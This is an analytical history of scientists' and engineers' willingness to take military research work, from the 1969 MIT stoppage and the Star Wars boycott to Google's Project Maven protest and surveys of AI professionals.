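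Over dinner in November 1968, three physics graduate students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) began planning a research strike. Kurt Gottfried, a physicist, rewrote their statement so that senior professors might sign it, and he recalled that it "struck a chord" because of Vietnam, a planned missile-defence system and Richard Nixon's election, according to EBSCO's *Union of Concerned Scientists Is Founded*. Students and faculty disagreed over the word "strike", which some thought too threatening, according to Inside Higher Ed. They settled on a one-day stoppage on 4 March 1969.

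Fifty senior faculty members signed the statement, now known as the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Founding Document* (1968). They complained that the government's actions in Vietnam had "shaken our confidence in its ability to make wise and humane decisions". They were denying the last premise of the race argument, that scientists can trust their government with what they build, but they did not argue that the Soviet Union had become harmless. They asked colleagues to turn research away from the military and students to think hard before helping to build destructive weapons, but did not ask anyone to promise to refuse such work.

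Groups at 40 or more colleges took part in the research stoppage, according to Physics Today's *Research Stoppage Focuses On National Science Goals* (1969). Several thousand people came to hear speakers at MIT, where the press office said research was continuing at close to its normal level. A physicist at Argonne National Laboratory helped organise a 16-hour "work-in" in reply. Eighteen MIT professors opposed the stoppage, but in their *Public Statement* they supported its aim of examining the consequences of science as one "to which all of us, without exception, can subscribe". They objected that very little research at MIT was antisocial, and that nobody could turn research on and off like a tap.

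The one-day stoppage is good evidence that many scientists disapproved of military research, but it doesn't show how many would have turned down a military job. Refusing one was also becoming harder as jobs for physicists grew scarce, and some of the people who protested against the war would soon need work. In January 1967, 895 physicists had registered with the profession's placement service, and 272 employers were looking to hire them. Two years later there were 1,285 physicists and only 167 employers.

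### Reagan's appeal and the pledge

In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan asked "the scientific community, who gave us nuclear weapons" to find a way to make those weapons "impotent and obsolete". The resulting programme was the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics called Star Wars. It was a plan to shoot down Soviet missiles before they reached their targets. Sensors would detect a launch and computers would calculate where each missile was going. Weapons, some in space, would then fire at the missiles as they rose, at the warheads as they coasted through space, and at any remaining warheads as they fell.

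Reagan asked scientists to build a defence against the enemy's weapons, which is a more attractive request than asking them to build a bigger bomb. His administration also appealed to the idea of a race with the Soviet Union, publishing a booklet in 1985 about Soviet research on missile defence.

That spring, the SDI Organization, the Pentagon office that ran the programme, started recruiting university researchers. It received about 3,000 inquiries and told prospective applicants that the academic response had been overwhelming. Physicists at Cornell and the University of Illinois who disagreed wrote petitions and later merged them into one pledge. In the text that the American Physical Society reproduces, the signers called SDI "ill conceived and dangerous" and promised "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds".

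The scientists boycotting missile-defence research gave an unusual reason for refusing. They said that taking part would lend their universities' names to a programme "of dubious scientific validity" just when its managers wanted prestigious institutions to help win support in Congress. They thought their reputations would make a difference, so even a physicist who expected to contribute nothing useful to a missile shield had a reason to stay out.

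Physics Today reported in November 1985 that 53 of the 73 physics professors at Illinois had signed by the end of September. By 13 May 1986, 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed, according to the magazine's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize*. Signers were a majority in 59 physics departments that the organisers classed as research departments. The Christian Science Monitor quoted organisers as saying that the total had reached nearly 7,000 by October, including almost 60% of the combined faculties of 20 top-ranked physics departments. The article is excerpted beside UC Berkeley CS Division's *Statement on Star Wars* (1985).

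A promise to refuse money measures willingness better than an opinion poll does, but some people gave up more than others by making one. A theorist who studied quarks was unlikely to get an SDI contract anyway, while others made a real sacrifice. Peter Meyers, an assistant professor of physics, said in The Press' *Scientists vow to spurn ‘star wars’* (1985) that "that's where the money is these days", and that other research funds were getting tight. Signing could also attract the Defense Department's attention. Donald Hicks, an undersecretary of defense, had told the Senate that he wasn't interested in funding people who openly rejected the department's aims, even for basic research.

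Scientists at government and industrial laboratories usually couldn't choose who paid for their work, and for some of them, pledging to refuse SDI money would have been close to promising to resign. About a dozen prominent scientists therefore sponsored a milder letter for them, which became *An Open Letter to the U.S. Congress* (1986). It asked Congress to limit SDI to exploratory research but didn't commit its signers to refusing SDI money.

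### Did the refusers fear the Soviet Union less?

Petitions attract people with strong views, so the Union of Concerned Scientists, which opposed SDI, paid a polling firm to interview 549 physicists chosen at random from the American Physical Society's directory. Physics Today gives the results:

| Question | Share of physicists |
|---|---|
| SDI is a step in the wrong direction / the right one | 54% / 29% |
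| Oppose / favour deploying it | 62% / 23% |
| Oppose / favour testing it | 49% / 43% |
| Favour / oppose basic laboratory research on it | 77% / 21% |
| Agree / disagree that the Soviets could develop effective countermeasures | 83% / 11% |

More of these physicists approved than disapproved of the Trident submarine, the cruise missile and the Stealth bomber, all meant for use against the Soviet Union. Almost half approved of Reagan's general performance. This makes it hard to argue that they opposed SDI because they had stopped worrying about the enemy or had turned against weapons.

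Two-thirds of them thought SDI was unlikely to protect the whole population, although more believed it could protect missile silos than doubted it. Sheldon Glashow, a Nobel laureate at Harvard, believed that the idea of a leak-proof shield offended physicists' scientific judgement more than their morals. These doubts also weakened the appeal to a race with the Soviet Union, because a physicist who thought such a shield impossible had little reason to fear that the Soviets would build one first, just as Bethe had seen no reason to race for an atomic bomb in 1940.

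Scientists also objected on moral and political grounds. The pledge called the programme dangerous, and the laboratory letter warned that even a partial defence would escalate the arms race and put treaties at risk. Rebecca Slayton's study of the boycott, *Discursive Choices*, argues that scientists moved between scientific and political arguments as they organised it. Physicists had an incentive to lead with the technical objection, because the public would defer to them on technical matters, so their published reasons may understate their dislike of the arms race.

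Bethe and Wheeler, who had differed over the hydrogen bomb, differed again over SDI. Bethe opposed it as unworkable and likely to fuel the arms race. Wheeler joined about 90 scientists, half of them physicists, in a group that called it unscientific to oppose the programme so early in its research. The group's spokesman was confident that thousands of other scientists agreed, but far fewer had put their names to its view than to the boycott pledge.

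Some who disliked SDI also disliked the boycott. Jack Ruina of MIT had deep concerns about the programme's goals, but in *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom* (Ruina) he urged extreme caution about pressing colleagues to refuse the money. At Cornell, some opponents wanted to ban SDI research from the campus but later gave up the idea. A university vice-president thought they had realised a ban would set a dangerous precedent.

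### David Parnas and the software

In May 1985 the SDI Organization invited David Parnas, a computer scientist at the University of Victoria in Canada, to join a nine-member panel on the computing that a missile defence would need. The job paid $1,000 a day. Parnas had a security clearance and had advised the Naval Research Laboratory since 1972. He resigned on 28 June and was the first scientist known to have quit after the organization hired him, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Doubting Consultant Quits ‘Star Wars’ Panel*.

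He sent eight short essays with his letter, and later published them as *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985). They begin by explaining why software is less reliable than other engineering products. In most traditional products, a small change in input causes a small change in output, so an engineer who tests a beam under several loads can predict how it will behave under the loads in between. But in software, changing a single value can send a program down a completely different path. Large programs have too many possible states to test them all, and mathematical proofs of their correctness quickly become too complicated to use.

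Programmers get around this by running software in real conditions and repairing it when it fails. Parnas had spent more than eight years working on software for military aircraft, where even small changes had to be tested on the ground and then in flight. He described how programmers travelled to Navy ships by helicopter and how trucks in Vietnam had debugging notes on their walls.

Nobody could rehearse a full nuclear attack to test missile-defence software, and the war would end before anyone could fix a mistake. The designers would have to make assumptions about Soviet warheads and decoys that the Soviet Union could change on the day of an attack. The software would run on a network of computers and sensors, some of which the attack might already have destroyed. Building the software would also be the largest software project ever attempted. Parnas did not expect artificial intelligence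 or automatic programming to solve these problems.

He concluded that Americans could never have much confidence in the system, even if it happened to work. They would therefore have to keep their missiles, and nuclear weapons would not become obsolete.

Other members of the panel said Parnas had been hasty, since their job was to find problems and try to solve them. Simon Worden, an official at the SDI Organization, had a better answer. He said it was a misconception that the aim was a perfect defence, and that the office was looking for a better way to deter war. A shield that might stop half the warheads could make a Soviet general hesitate, even if no American would trust it to protect a city. Parnas's argument is very strong against the goal that Reagan announced, but weaker against this one.

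His resignation is useful evidence because several common explanations for refusing don't fit. He had no general objection to weapons research, he had already accepted secret work, and he gave up a generous fee. In *Professor Parnas Strikes Back at the Star-Warriors* (Parnas, 1987), he said the public was being misled and he did not want to take part in a fraud. This objection did not depend on doubting anything the government told him about the Soviet Union.

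### Strategic Computing and the race with Japan

Parnas was writing about software for fighting a nuclear war, but the Pentagon was also paying for AI more directly. In October 1983 its research agency, DARPA, announced Strategic Computing, a plan to spend about $600 million over five years on intelligent machines. DARPA promised the Army a vehicle that could drive itself, the Air Force an electronic assistant for pilots, and the Navy a system to help commanders manage a battle at sea.

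Competition with Japan helped sell the programme. In 1982 the Japanese government began its Fifth Generation project, a ten-year effort to build computers that could reason. Edward Feigenbaum, an AI researcher at Stanford, and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned in *The Fifth Generation* (1983) that America could lose its lead in computing. Japan was an American ally, so the rivalry was economic, not existential. The military case for the programme concerned the Soviet Union, whose larger forces the Pentagon hoped to offset with better technology.

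Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, a group that began among researchers at Xerox's Palo Alto laboratory, opposed the plan. In a 1984 assessment, three of its members, Severo Ornstein, Brian Smith and Lucy Suchman, argued that AI systems fail in situations their designers haven't foreseen, which are common in war. They feared that the programme would encourage commanders to hand over decisions, possibly including nuclear ones, to unreliable machines.

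This early AI race is weak evidence about whether fear of a rival leads scientists to join secret projects. DARPA had paid for much of the AI research at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon since the 1960s, and a professor there could join Strategic Computing without changing jobs or, in many cases, doing anything secret. Competition from Japan was a good argument for getting Congress to fund the work, but the researchers who received the money would probably have wanted it even without a Japanese rival.

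### Who took the missile-defence money

The boycott did not stop SDI from recruiting. Most of its money went to aerospace companies and government laboratories, where few people had signed the petitions. Worden said that very little of the research was basic science, and that only a small percentage of engineers and technical staff had signed. He had an interest in playing down the boycott, but he was probably right that it was strongest among the people the programme needed least.

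Universities took some of the money too. The director of electrical engineering at Cornell estimated that between a fifth and a quarter of his faculty had shown interest in SDI contracts, especially those who worked on microwaves, electronic devices and particle beams. The programme could use their skills and pay for research they already wanted to do. Physics Today reported in June 1986 that SDI and the Pentagon were funding a growing share of physics research even as more physicists signed petitions.

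Research at the national laboratories changed as their funding changed. Brookhaven, which did not make weapons, had started two SDI projects costing a total of $15.5 million. At Argonne, funding for SDI and arms-control research was rising while support for energy and environmental work declined. A scientist there could move into missile-defence work without concluding that the Soviet threat had grown.

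The boycott may have affected politics more than the research itself. Congress repeatedly gave SDI less than Reagan requested, and opponents could point to thousands of scientists who had pledged to refuse its funding. But legislators were also worried about the deficit and the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences, so nobody can say how much of the reduction the pledge caused. There is no good evidence that a shortage of willing scientists delayed the work.

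One important scientist, Peter Hagelstein, did leave. He had worked at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, the country's second nuclear weapons laboratory, where he designed the x-ray laser that helped inspire SDI. The Scientist's *So They Say* reports that he resigned, sold his house, told the laboratory he had flu and went into hiding. It adds that he gave up some of the most challenging problems in physics, a defensive purpose that eased the conscience, and more funding than anyone had seen since the Apollo programme.

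### Gusterson among the weapons scientists

Hugh Gusterson, an anthropologist who had campaigned against nuclear weapons, wanted to know why anyone would take a job like Hagelstein's. He had once debated a Livermore weapons designer at a high school and been surprised to like him. In 1987 he moved to Livermore to study the scientists there, according to MIT News' *Anthropologist explores weapons-science culture*.

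He had no clearance, so the cafeteria was the only part of the laboratory he could enter. He spent two years living in three houses with people who worked there. He went to church with the scientists, drank in their bars and joined the laboratory's baseball and basketball teams. He also recorded life histories. The first designer he interviewed talked for three hours and gave him the names of five colleagues, who introduced him to others, until he had met dozens.

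In his talk *Who Are Nuclear Weapons Scientists?* (Gusterson), Gusterson says that the weapons scientists he met were not motivated by passionate hostility to Communism. He had expected to find conservatives worried about Communist domination, but more were liberals than conservatives, and some had marched for civil rights or protested against the Vietnam War. About 70% of the scientists were active Christians.

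When he asked why they had taken a job at Livermore after graduate school, they talked about the relaxed atmosphere, the teamwork, the supercomputers and the lasers, and said little about politics. Many had wanted to avoid a university career, with its lower pay, endless grant proposals and fight for tenure. Once there, they became absorbed in the physics. Designers competed to get more explosive power out of less plutonium, and worked up to 80 hours a week before a test.

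Fear of Communism did motivate some of them. That first designer came from an aristocratic family in North Korea and had escaped as a young man. Gusterson told The New York Times that the designer wanted to contribute to the struggle against Communism (*Finding Rich Fodder in Nuclear Scientists*, Dreifus, 2002). Another man had protested against the Vietnam War in graduate school. He went to Livermore partly because physics jobs were scarce when he finished his degree, and partly because he reasoned that conventional weapons would actually kill people, while nuclear weapons would save lives by strengthening deterrence.

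Belief in deterrence was much more common than hatred of the Soviet Union. The scientists told Gusterson that their weapons kept the peace and that nobody would ever use them. Some thought this made nuclear weapons more ethical than napalm or land mines. Deterrence requires an enemy, so the Soviet Union was always part of their reasoning, but they didn't need to believe that it was ahead or about to attack.

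The Livermore employees Gusterson interviewed mostly cited deterrence when he asked about ethics, but working conditions when he asked why they had taken the job. They may have learned to justify the work as deterrence after they arrived. *Nuclear Rites* (1996), his book about Livermore, argues that the laboratory reshapes its employees as it trains them, and "molds their fears, their joys, and their excitements", in a passage that the Los Alamos Study Group quotes. The book also quotes Donald King, an administrator who quit and joined the antinuclear movement. King thought most employees had come, as he had, because they needed work and the pay was good.

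This evidence has limits. Scientists introduced Gusterson to their friends, who may have thought as they did. He arrived towards the end of the Cold War, when relations with Moscow were improving, and asked people to recall decisions they had made years earlier, sometimes when the Soviet Union seemed more frightening. The scientists he interviewed had joined and stayed, so he could not learn how many others had turned down the same well-paid work.

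Other accounts from inside the laboratories are similar. *At Peace With The Bomb*, by a physicist who spent a whole career in the nuclear weapons establishment, lists high pay, job security and generous pensions among the attractions of working there. It also describes colleagues who said they worked on nuclear weapons so that nobody would ever use them.

The collapse of the Soviet Union in 1991 tested these motives. Gusterson found people at Livermore more worried about losing their work than glad to leave, especially after the United States stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1992. If fear of the Soviet Union had been keeping them there, some should have been glad. One put a sign on his office door that read "Will work for food." George Craig, who had designed weapons at the laboratory for 20 years, called himself a displaced person after it told him in 1994 to find a project that didn't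 involve nuclear weapons or look for another job (Los Angeles Times, 1994).

The anxiety eased when the Clinton administration agreed to pay for machines that could simulate parts of a nuclear explosion. In his talk, Gusterson says the laboratories later employed about as many weapons scientists as during the Cold War, and that the country was spending more on nuclear weapons research than it had on average while the Soviet Union existed.

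## Project Maven and the refusals of 2018

The nuclear weapons laboratories could hire physicists straight out of graduate school and teach them the rest. The Pentagon couldn't do the same for artificial intelligence, because by 2017 most of the leading work was done at internet companies. Officials had to persuade the companies to help, and in 2018 they found that they had to persuade the employees too.

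### Sorting drone video

Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, founded Project Maven in April 2017. In his memo, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017), he wrote that the military had to adopt AI much faster to keep its advantage over "increasingly capable adversaries and competitors". The project's more modest first task was to provide software to help analysts, because the war against the Islamic State was producing more drone video than they could watch.

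Maven used computer vision, software that finds and classifies objects in images. People labelled vehicles and other objects in existing footage, and engineers trained a program on those examples until it could pick out similar objects in new footage. The team started with 38 classes of object, according to the Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year's End*.

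The first versions of the program examined each frame of video separately, so their markings flickered on and off, and operators in Somalia soon stopped using them. Kraus (2026) reports in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Katrina Manson's history of the project, that the program later spotted someone hiding in bushes whom no human analyst had seen, but that more than half of its detections were still wrong.

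Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran Maven, wanted to work with Google more than any other company. He first approached DeepMind and Google Brain, its two main AI research groups. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix 2026), Manson says that DeepMind didn't respond and that Cukor made no progress with Google Brain. Google Cloud, which was looking for customers, took the work on an 18-month contract. The researchers Cukor most wanted may never have considered his offer, so his failure to recruit them is not evidence that they were unwilling.

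### The protest at Google

Google kept its role quiet by working through another contractor, ECS Federal. In an email quoted by The Intercept (2018), a member of the sales team said the terms barred press releases without mutual consent, but warned that Google's involvement "will eventually get out".

In late February 2018, an employee wrote about Maven on Google's internal social network without permission. Several senior engineers had already taken their concerns to management. In March, Conger and Cameron broke the story in *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones*. Google told them that its software flagged images for human review, worked on unclassified data and was "for non-offensive uses only".

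At a company meeting that month, an employee said she had left the Defense Department to avoid contributing to military technology. She asked how she could tell management that this was not okay. Google co-founder Sergey Brin replied that being able to ask the question there gave her a powerful voice, according to *Inside Google’s Civil War* (Kowitt, 2019).

Staff then wrote to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, and the letter reached The New York Times in April. About 3,000 people had signed by then, and nearly 5,000 eventually did. Fortune (2018) reported that Diane Greene, who ran Google Cloud, promised a set of ethical principles and said she was sorry the company had signed the contract without any. Organisers raised Maven at every weekly meeting, and a few employees refused to interview job candidates.

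In May, about a dozen employees resigned. Some objected to using AI in drone warfare or to any military work. They also complained to Gizmodo (2018) that executives had stopped listening, and some were unhappy about Google's sponsorship of a conservative political conference and its record on diversity. Laura Nolan, an engineer in Ireland, more clearly refused the work itself. She said her own job would have enabled later stages of Maven, and she quit over it.

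On 1 June, Greene told staff that Google would not renew the contract when it expired in March 2019. According to Engadget's *Google reportedly won’t renew its controversial military AI contract* (2018), she said the backlash had been bad for the company. Pichai later said, "We don't run the company by referendum", and added that he had listened to the people actually building AI. If so, the views of a few specialists whom Google could not easily replace may have counted for more than thousands of signatures.

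### The letter and its critics

Global News' *Google employees ask tech giant to pull out of Pentagon AI project* reproduces the letter, which begins, "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war." The signers asked Pichai to cancel Maven and promise that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build "warfare technology".

Greene had assured them that the software would not fly drones or launch weapons. They replied that this ruled out only a few direct uses, and that once the military had the technology, it could easily use it for those tasks. In effect, they doubted the fourth premise of the race argument, that a government can be trusted with what its scientists build. They also rejected the excuse that Microsoft and Amazon were taking part, writing that Google could not "outsource the moral responsibility" for its technology. They spent much of the rest of the letter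 warning that Maven would damage Google's brand, its users' trust and its ability to hire.

Later events supported their main prediction. Manson told The Wire China that Maven's founders always had targeting in mind, although for several years they avoided the word even among themselves. By 2022, US forces were using Maven to pass Ukraine the locations of possible Russian targets, as many as 267 in one day. A general who had overseen that work agreed with Manson that Maven was a weapons system.

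Work answered the protesters at a conference on 26 June 2018, after Google had decided to withdraw. He had chosen drone video because he thought it would be the least objectionable use of AI. He asked staff who worried that the software might take lives to consider whether it might save 500 American lives, according to Defense One's *Google’s Withdrawal from Pentagon AI Project Risks US Lives, Says Work* (2018). His number was hypothetical, but the argument is serious, because an analyst who misses a civilian in the footage can get that civilian killed. After an American drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, a member of the Maven team claimed that they would have lived if Google's staff had not delayed the project. Nobody can check that claim, and Maven had continued without Google.

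Chris Lynch, who recruited technologists for the Pentagon, told the Center for Public Integrity that AI was coming to warfare whatever Google did, and that without the best engineers the government would pay "somebody who is far less capable" to build a worse product. On this argument, the government needs the best engineers even though others would do the work if they refused, because the others would make more mistakes. An engineer could accept this while believing that no foreign country threatened the United States.

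### Did anyone warn the staff about China?

Work founded Maven with China in mind. According to Manson, he thought China had spent ten years studying American weaknesses in war and was finding ways around American firepower. He expected AI and autonomous machines to restore the lead that nuclear weapons, and later precision-guided ones, had given the United States. The Defense Innovation Board, a group of technology executives and others who advised the Pentagon, also compared the race to adopt AI with the 1940s race for nuclear weapons.

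Little of this seems to have reached Google's employees before they protested. Cukor had told a technology conference in 2017 that "We are in an AI arms race", but the competitors he then described, according to the Pentagon's report of his speech, were internet companies. Inside Google, executives described Maven as defensive and told staff that it was "only" a $9 million project, although leaked emails showed they hoped it would grow to $250 million a year. Managers appealed to support for "our" military, but Kowitt found that this did not always persuade a global workforce. Neither Kowitt, who interviewed 32 current and former employees, nor Gizmodo describes an executive telling staff that China would get ahead if they refused.

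Executives had a reason not to mention a contest with China, because they were presenting Maven as a small pilot that used open-source software, and few people would believe that the outcome depended on such a project. Maven was also first used against the Islamic State, which had no comparable AI programme.

Officials began making the appeal publicly after they had lost. At the June conference, Work complained that the same employees did not object to Google's AI research centre in China, and asserted that the Chinese military would use anything that came out of it. Josh Marcuse, the director of the Defense Innovation Board, said he didn't want "to show up to a smart battlefield with a dumb weapon". Two days later, a Pentagon memo warned about 50 officials that the department had "stumbled unprepared into a contest over the strategic narrative". In November General Joe Dunford, the country's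 top military officer, criticised companies that worked hard to enter the Chinese market and then refused to work for the American military.

The activists had partly answered this charge by then. In August The Intercept revealed that Google was developing Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China, and staff protested against that too. Meredith Whittaker, who led a research group at Google, took part in both campaigns. Jack Poulson, a senior research scientist, quit over Dragonfly and told Kowitt that five or six colleagues had already quit over it. By the end of the year Google had reassigned everyone working on Dragonfly. Dunford could fairly accuse Google of inconsistency, but not the employees who opposed both projects, because they had objected to helping either government do things they thought were wrong.

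The protest is therefore a weak test of whether fear of a rival would bring reluctant engineers into secret work, because their employer had given them almost no reason to think that China might win something important if they turned down the military project.

### Microsoft and the JEDI contract

The Pentagon was also looking for a company to run its main cloud-computing system, the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI), under a contract worth up to $10 billion. Google dropped out in October 2018, citing its new AI principles (Detrick, 2018, *Google Passes on a $10 Billion Pentagon Cloud Contract*). It also said it lacked government certifications required for parts of the work.

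A few days later, anonymous Microsoft employees published an open letter asking their company not to bid. They quoted a defence official who said JEDI was about increasing the department's lethality. Microsoft went ahead with its bid. Brad Smith, its president, replied that the people who defend the country should have access to its best technology, and that employees who objected could ask to move to other work. He added that Microsoft could have more influence on the rules for military AI if it stayed involved.

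Several differences help explain why the companies acted differently. Microsoft had sold to the military for decades, so its staff had little reason to be surprised that it was a defence contractor. Google had recruited people with the motto "Don't be evil" and encouraged them to challenge decisions, and it had hidden Maven from most of them. The Microsoft letter gave no names or number of signers, so the company's managers could not tell how many people might leave. Smith had also offered objectors a way to stay at the company without doing the work.

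Microsoft also had a much better chance of winning. It already offered a cloud service that could hold secret data, and in early 2018 Google did not. Google may have withdrawn because of its principles, but they also gave it a respectable reason to leave a competition it was likely to lose. Microsoft won the contract in 2019. After years of disputes, the Pentagon cancelled it in July 2021 and planned to divide the work between Microsoft and Amazon (Nix and Capaccio, 2021).

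### The KAIST boycott and the weapons pledge

In the same week that the Google letter became public, more than 50 AI researchers from about 30 countries announced a boycott of KAIST, a leading South Korean university, because it had opened a military AI laboratory with the arms manufacturer Hanwha Systems. The researchers, led by Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales, said they would not visit KAIST, host its staff or work with it until its president, Sung-Chul Shin, promised that the laboratory would not develop autonomous weapons without meaningful human control. Shin did so almost at once, and Walsh ended the boycott within days.

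South Korea has a hostile, nuclear-armed neighbour, so a Korean engineer deciding whether to join the laboratory might have considered the threat to the country's survival. Most of the boycotters lived elsewhere, and nobody had asked them to join. Their success shows that a university values its international reputation, but it is weak evidence of whether Korean researchers were willing to join. The laboratory stayed open. Shin had promised not to build one kind of weapon, and the boycotters accepted that other military research would continue.

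In July 2018 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, published a pledge against lethal autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without human intervention. About 2,400 people and 160 organisations signed it at first, including DeepMind and its three founders. They promised to "neither participate in nor support the development, manufacture, trade, or use" of such weapons.

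The signers treated rivalry as a reason for restraint. They warned that one group acting alone could start an arms race that the world had no means to manage. James Franck's committee had made much the same argument about the atomic bomb in 1945.

Most signers gave up little by making the pledge, since few AI researchers had been planning to build weapons of this kind. The pledge's definition of these weapons also excluded Maven, because a person still reviewed what the software found. A researcher could keep the pledge and work on Maven, or oppose Maven and refuse to sign because the pledge didn't go far enough. The number of signatures therefore shows wide disapproval of one possible weapon, but not how many researchers would turn down other military work.

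### How many employees agreed?

Google and its parent company had more than 100,000 employees by 2019, so the nearly 5,000 who signed the Maven letter were about one in twenty. Google called the activists a small but vocal group that did not represent the rest. The activists began jokingly calling themselves the "entitled vocal majority" after one employee publicly described them as the "entitled vocal minority".

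Neither side could know who was right. Some employees who didn't sign must have supported Maven, but others may have agreed with the letter and worried about their careers, or not cared much either way. Signers had chosen to take part and were probably easier to reach through colleagues who already felt strongly. A survey of a few hundred employees picked at random would have been better evidence than 5,000 voluntary signatures, which is why surveys of AI professionals are a useful check on protests.

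The letter is also better evidence of what its signers approved of than of what they would do. Hardly any of them worked on Maven. For every employee who resigned over the project, several hundred signed and stayed, though many had no reason to leave once Google agreed to let the contract expire.

### Maven without Google

Because of the protest, the Pentagon lost the company that Cukor had most wanted, but Maven continued. More than a dozen large defence firms offered to take over. The military kept using Google's algorithms in Afghanistan until the contract ended. A startup called Xnor.ai then maintained them until early 2020, when Apple bought the startup and stopped the work. Google also remained partly involved. In a 2019 email that The Intercept (2019) obtained, Kent Walker, a senior vice president, said that an unnamed contractor would use Google's basic cloud computing for some of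 the Maven work.

Microsoft received about $30 million for Maven-related work from 2019 and Amazon about $20 million from 2020, according to Data Center Dynamics. Cukor also persuaded Palantir, a data-analysis company, to build the system through which officers now see Maven's results. Poulson, in *Pentagon certified Palantir as only supplier for artificial intelligence targeting tool*, questions the common claim that Palantir took over from Google, because public records don't show what Amazon and Microsoft went on doing.

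The staff did win a promise from Google, which said in its AI principles of June 2018 that it would not build AI for surveillance that violated international norms, or for weapons or other technologies mainly meant "to cause or directly facilitate injury to people". But Google did not accept the demand to give up warfare technology altogether, and said it would keep working with the military on cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue.

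Google removed the promise on weapons in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind and a signer of the 2018 pledge, co-wrote the post announcing the change. Memorandum quotes the post as citing "a global competition taking place for AI leadership", which it argued democracies should lead. Hassabis's own pledge covered only autonomous weapons, so dropping the company's rule did not break it. But Google's leaders were now citing competition to their staff, which they do not seem to have done in 2018. By 2026 the company had also agreed to classified work.

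Manson thinks friction with China did a lot to change technology executives' minds, helped by an effort in the military and Congress to present defence work as patriotic. The executives also had a growing market to consider, because the Pentagon was rushing to buy the large language models their companies were building. It is hard to say how much each of these mattered.

The companies' change of position is also poor evidence of what their engineers thought. After 2018, many companies put government work into separate divisions and staffed them with veterans, who were already comfortable with defence work. Employees who objected could work elsewhere in the company. This let the companies expand their military business without persuading most of the protesters.

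## Surveys of AI professionals

The Maven protest did not show how many people in AI agreed with the engineers who signed the letter. Several research groups tried to find out by surveying people who had not come forward on their own. The survey that dealt most directly with willingness came from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University.

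Aiken, Kagan and Page (2020), in *“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”*, searched LinkedIn for people who listed skills such as machine learning and worked at AI companies in six American metropolitan areas. Between March and May 2020 they emailed 3,995 of them and got 160 replies, some incomplete. In the title, "cool projects" is one respondent's best reason to do AI work for the Pentagon, and the other phrase is a respondent's best reason not to.

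Of the 140 people who answered the general question, 38% felt positive about working on a Pentagon-funded AI project, nearly 40% were neutral and less than a quarter were negative. If they were typical, only a minority of the profession objected to military work as such. However, these answers are more than six years old and predate Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

When people explained in their own words why someone might take such work, about 65% mentioned doing good, most often for the country. One wrote of "securing the safety of the United States against non-state and state threats". About 40% mentioned research opportunities or funding. But when they chose from a list of benefits, interesting problems came first and access to unique resources second, while just under half picked civic duty. Aiken and colleagues suggest that people may think first of doing good but find other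 benefits more compelling when reminded of them. When Gusterson asked weapons scientists at Livermore why they had come, they also talked more about the work than about the enemy.

Civic duty was the only listed benefit that people with positive and negative views of Pentagon work chose at statistically similar rates. Those with negative views seem to have understood the patriotic case for the work about as well as everyone else, but they objected to what the Pentagon would do with the results. In the written answers, 59% of respondents gave causing harm as the best reason to stay away. One worried about harming people indirectly by "encouraging saber rattling instead of diplomacy", which resembles the objection that racing makes a rival race too.

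People who felt positive about Pentagon work were more likely to name clearance and classification rules as a drawback than people who felt negative, of whom only 6% (one of 17) did so. Someone who doesn't want to build weapons has little reason to care about these rules. Secrecy may therefore deter some of the people who would otherwise be easiest to recruit.

People who had worked on Pentagon projects, or knew more about them, tended to view them more positively. In a press report on CSET's website, Aiken called this relationship significant but not causal. Experience may reassure people, or people with no objection may be more likely to take such jobs. Only 17% of the engineers said they always knew who was funding their projects.

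### Foreign threats as a reason to join

Aiken and colleagues came close to testing the claim about fear of a rival when they asked people which of nine changes would make them more willing to work on a Pentagon AI contract. One was an increased threat to the United States from foreign adversaries. Among people who already felt positive about the work, 40% chose this change, compared with 9% (three of 33) of those who felt negative.

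A growing threat appealed mainly to people who were already inclined to take part. This evidence suggests that it would change the minds of few scientists who would otherwise refuse. A much larger share of the negative group, 45%, said they would be more willing to do administrative or other non-combat work. The chance to provide a global benefit, such as humanitarian relief, appealed to the most people in both groups.

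However, the question only loosely matched the race appeal. Its wording did not include a named rival or the possibility of anyone building a dangerous technology first. It also concerned an increase in the threat, so a person who already thought China very dangerous might not have ticked the box. And an engineer could say that a threat would make them more willing and still turn the job down. Hans Bethe's position in 1950 would have been hard to record on such a form, since he took the Soviet threat seriously but denied that a hydrogen bomb was a good answer to it.

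A majority of respondents also said they would be more willing if the money was only for basic research, which has no particular use in view. Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia, AI researchers in Montreal who urge colleagues to refuse military money, argue in *The implicated scientist* (2026) that this distinction should not reassure researchers much. They rely on a study of Pentagon grant announcements from 2007 to 2023, which concluded that the label "basic research" gives scientists moral shelter while drawing them into a military agenda. Some announcements, for example, favoured proposals that would train students "for the defense workforce".

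If that is right, some of the people in the CSET survey would accept work they would have rejected if its purpose had been described differently. They wouldn't necessarily be wrong to accept, because research on how neural networks learn, for example, can have many uses besides military ones. But a recruiter could then get more volunteers by changing how a project is described, without changing anyone's opinion of the enemy.

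### Disaster relief and battlefield headsets

Aiken and colleagues also ran an experiment in which each participant read one of five short descriptions of a Pentagon contract their company might bid for, then said how willing they would be to work on it. Two of the contracts were for predicting extreme weather to help with disaster relief, one in the United States and one with allies around the world. Two were for augmented-reality headsets, which overlay information on what a soldier sees, one for American forces and one with allies. The fifth was for the Pentagon's back-office operations.

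For American disaster relief, 86% were willing, compared with 81% for global disaster relief and 42% for the American battlefield project. A project's purpose made a large difference to willingness, but whether it was American or international had no significant effect.

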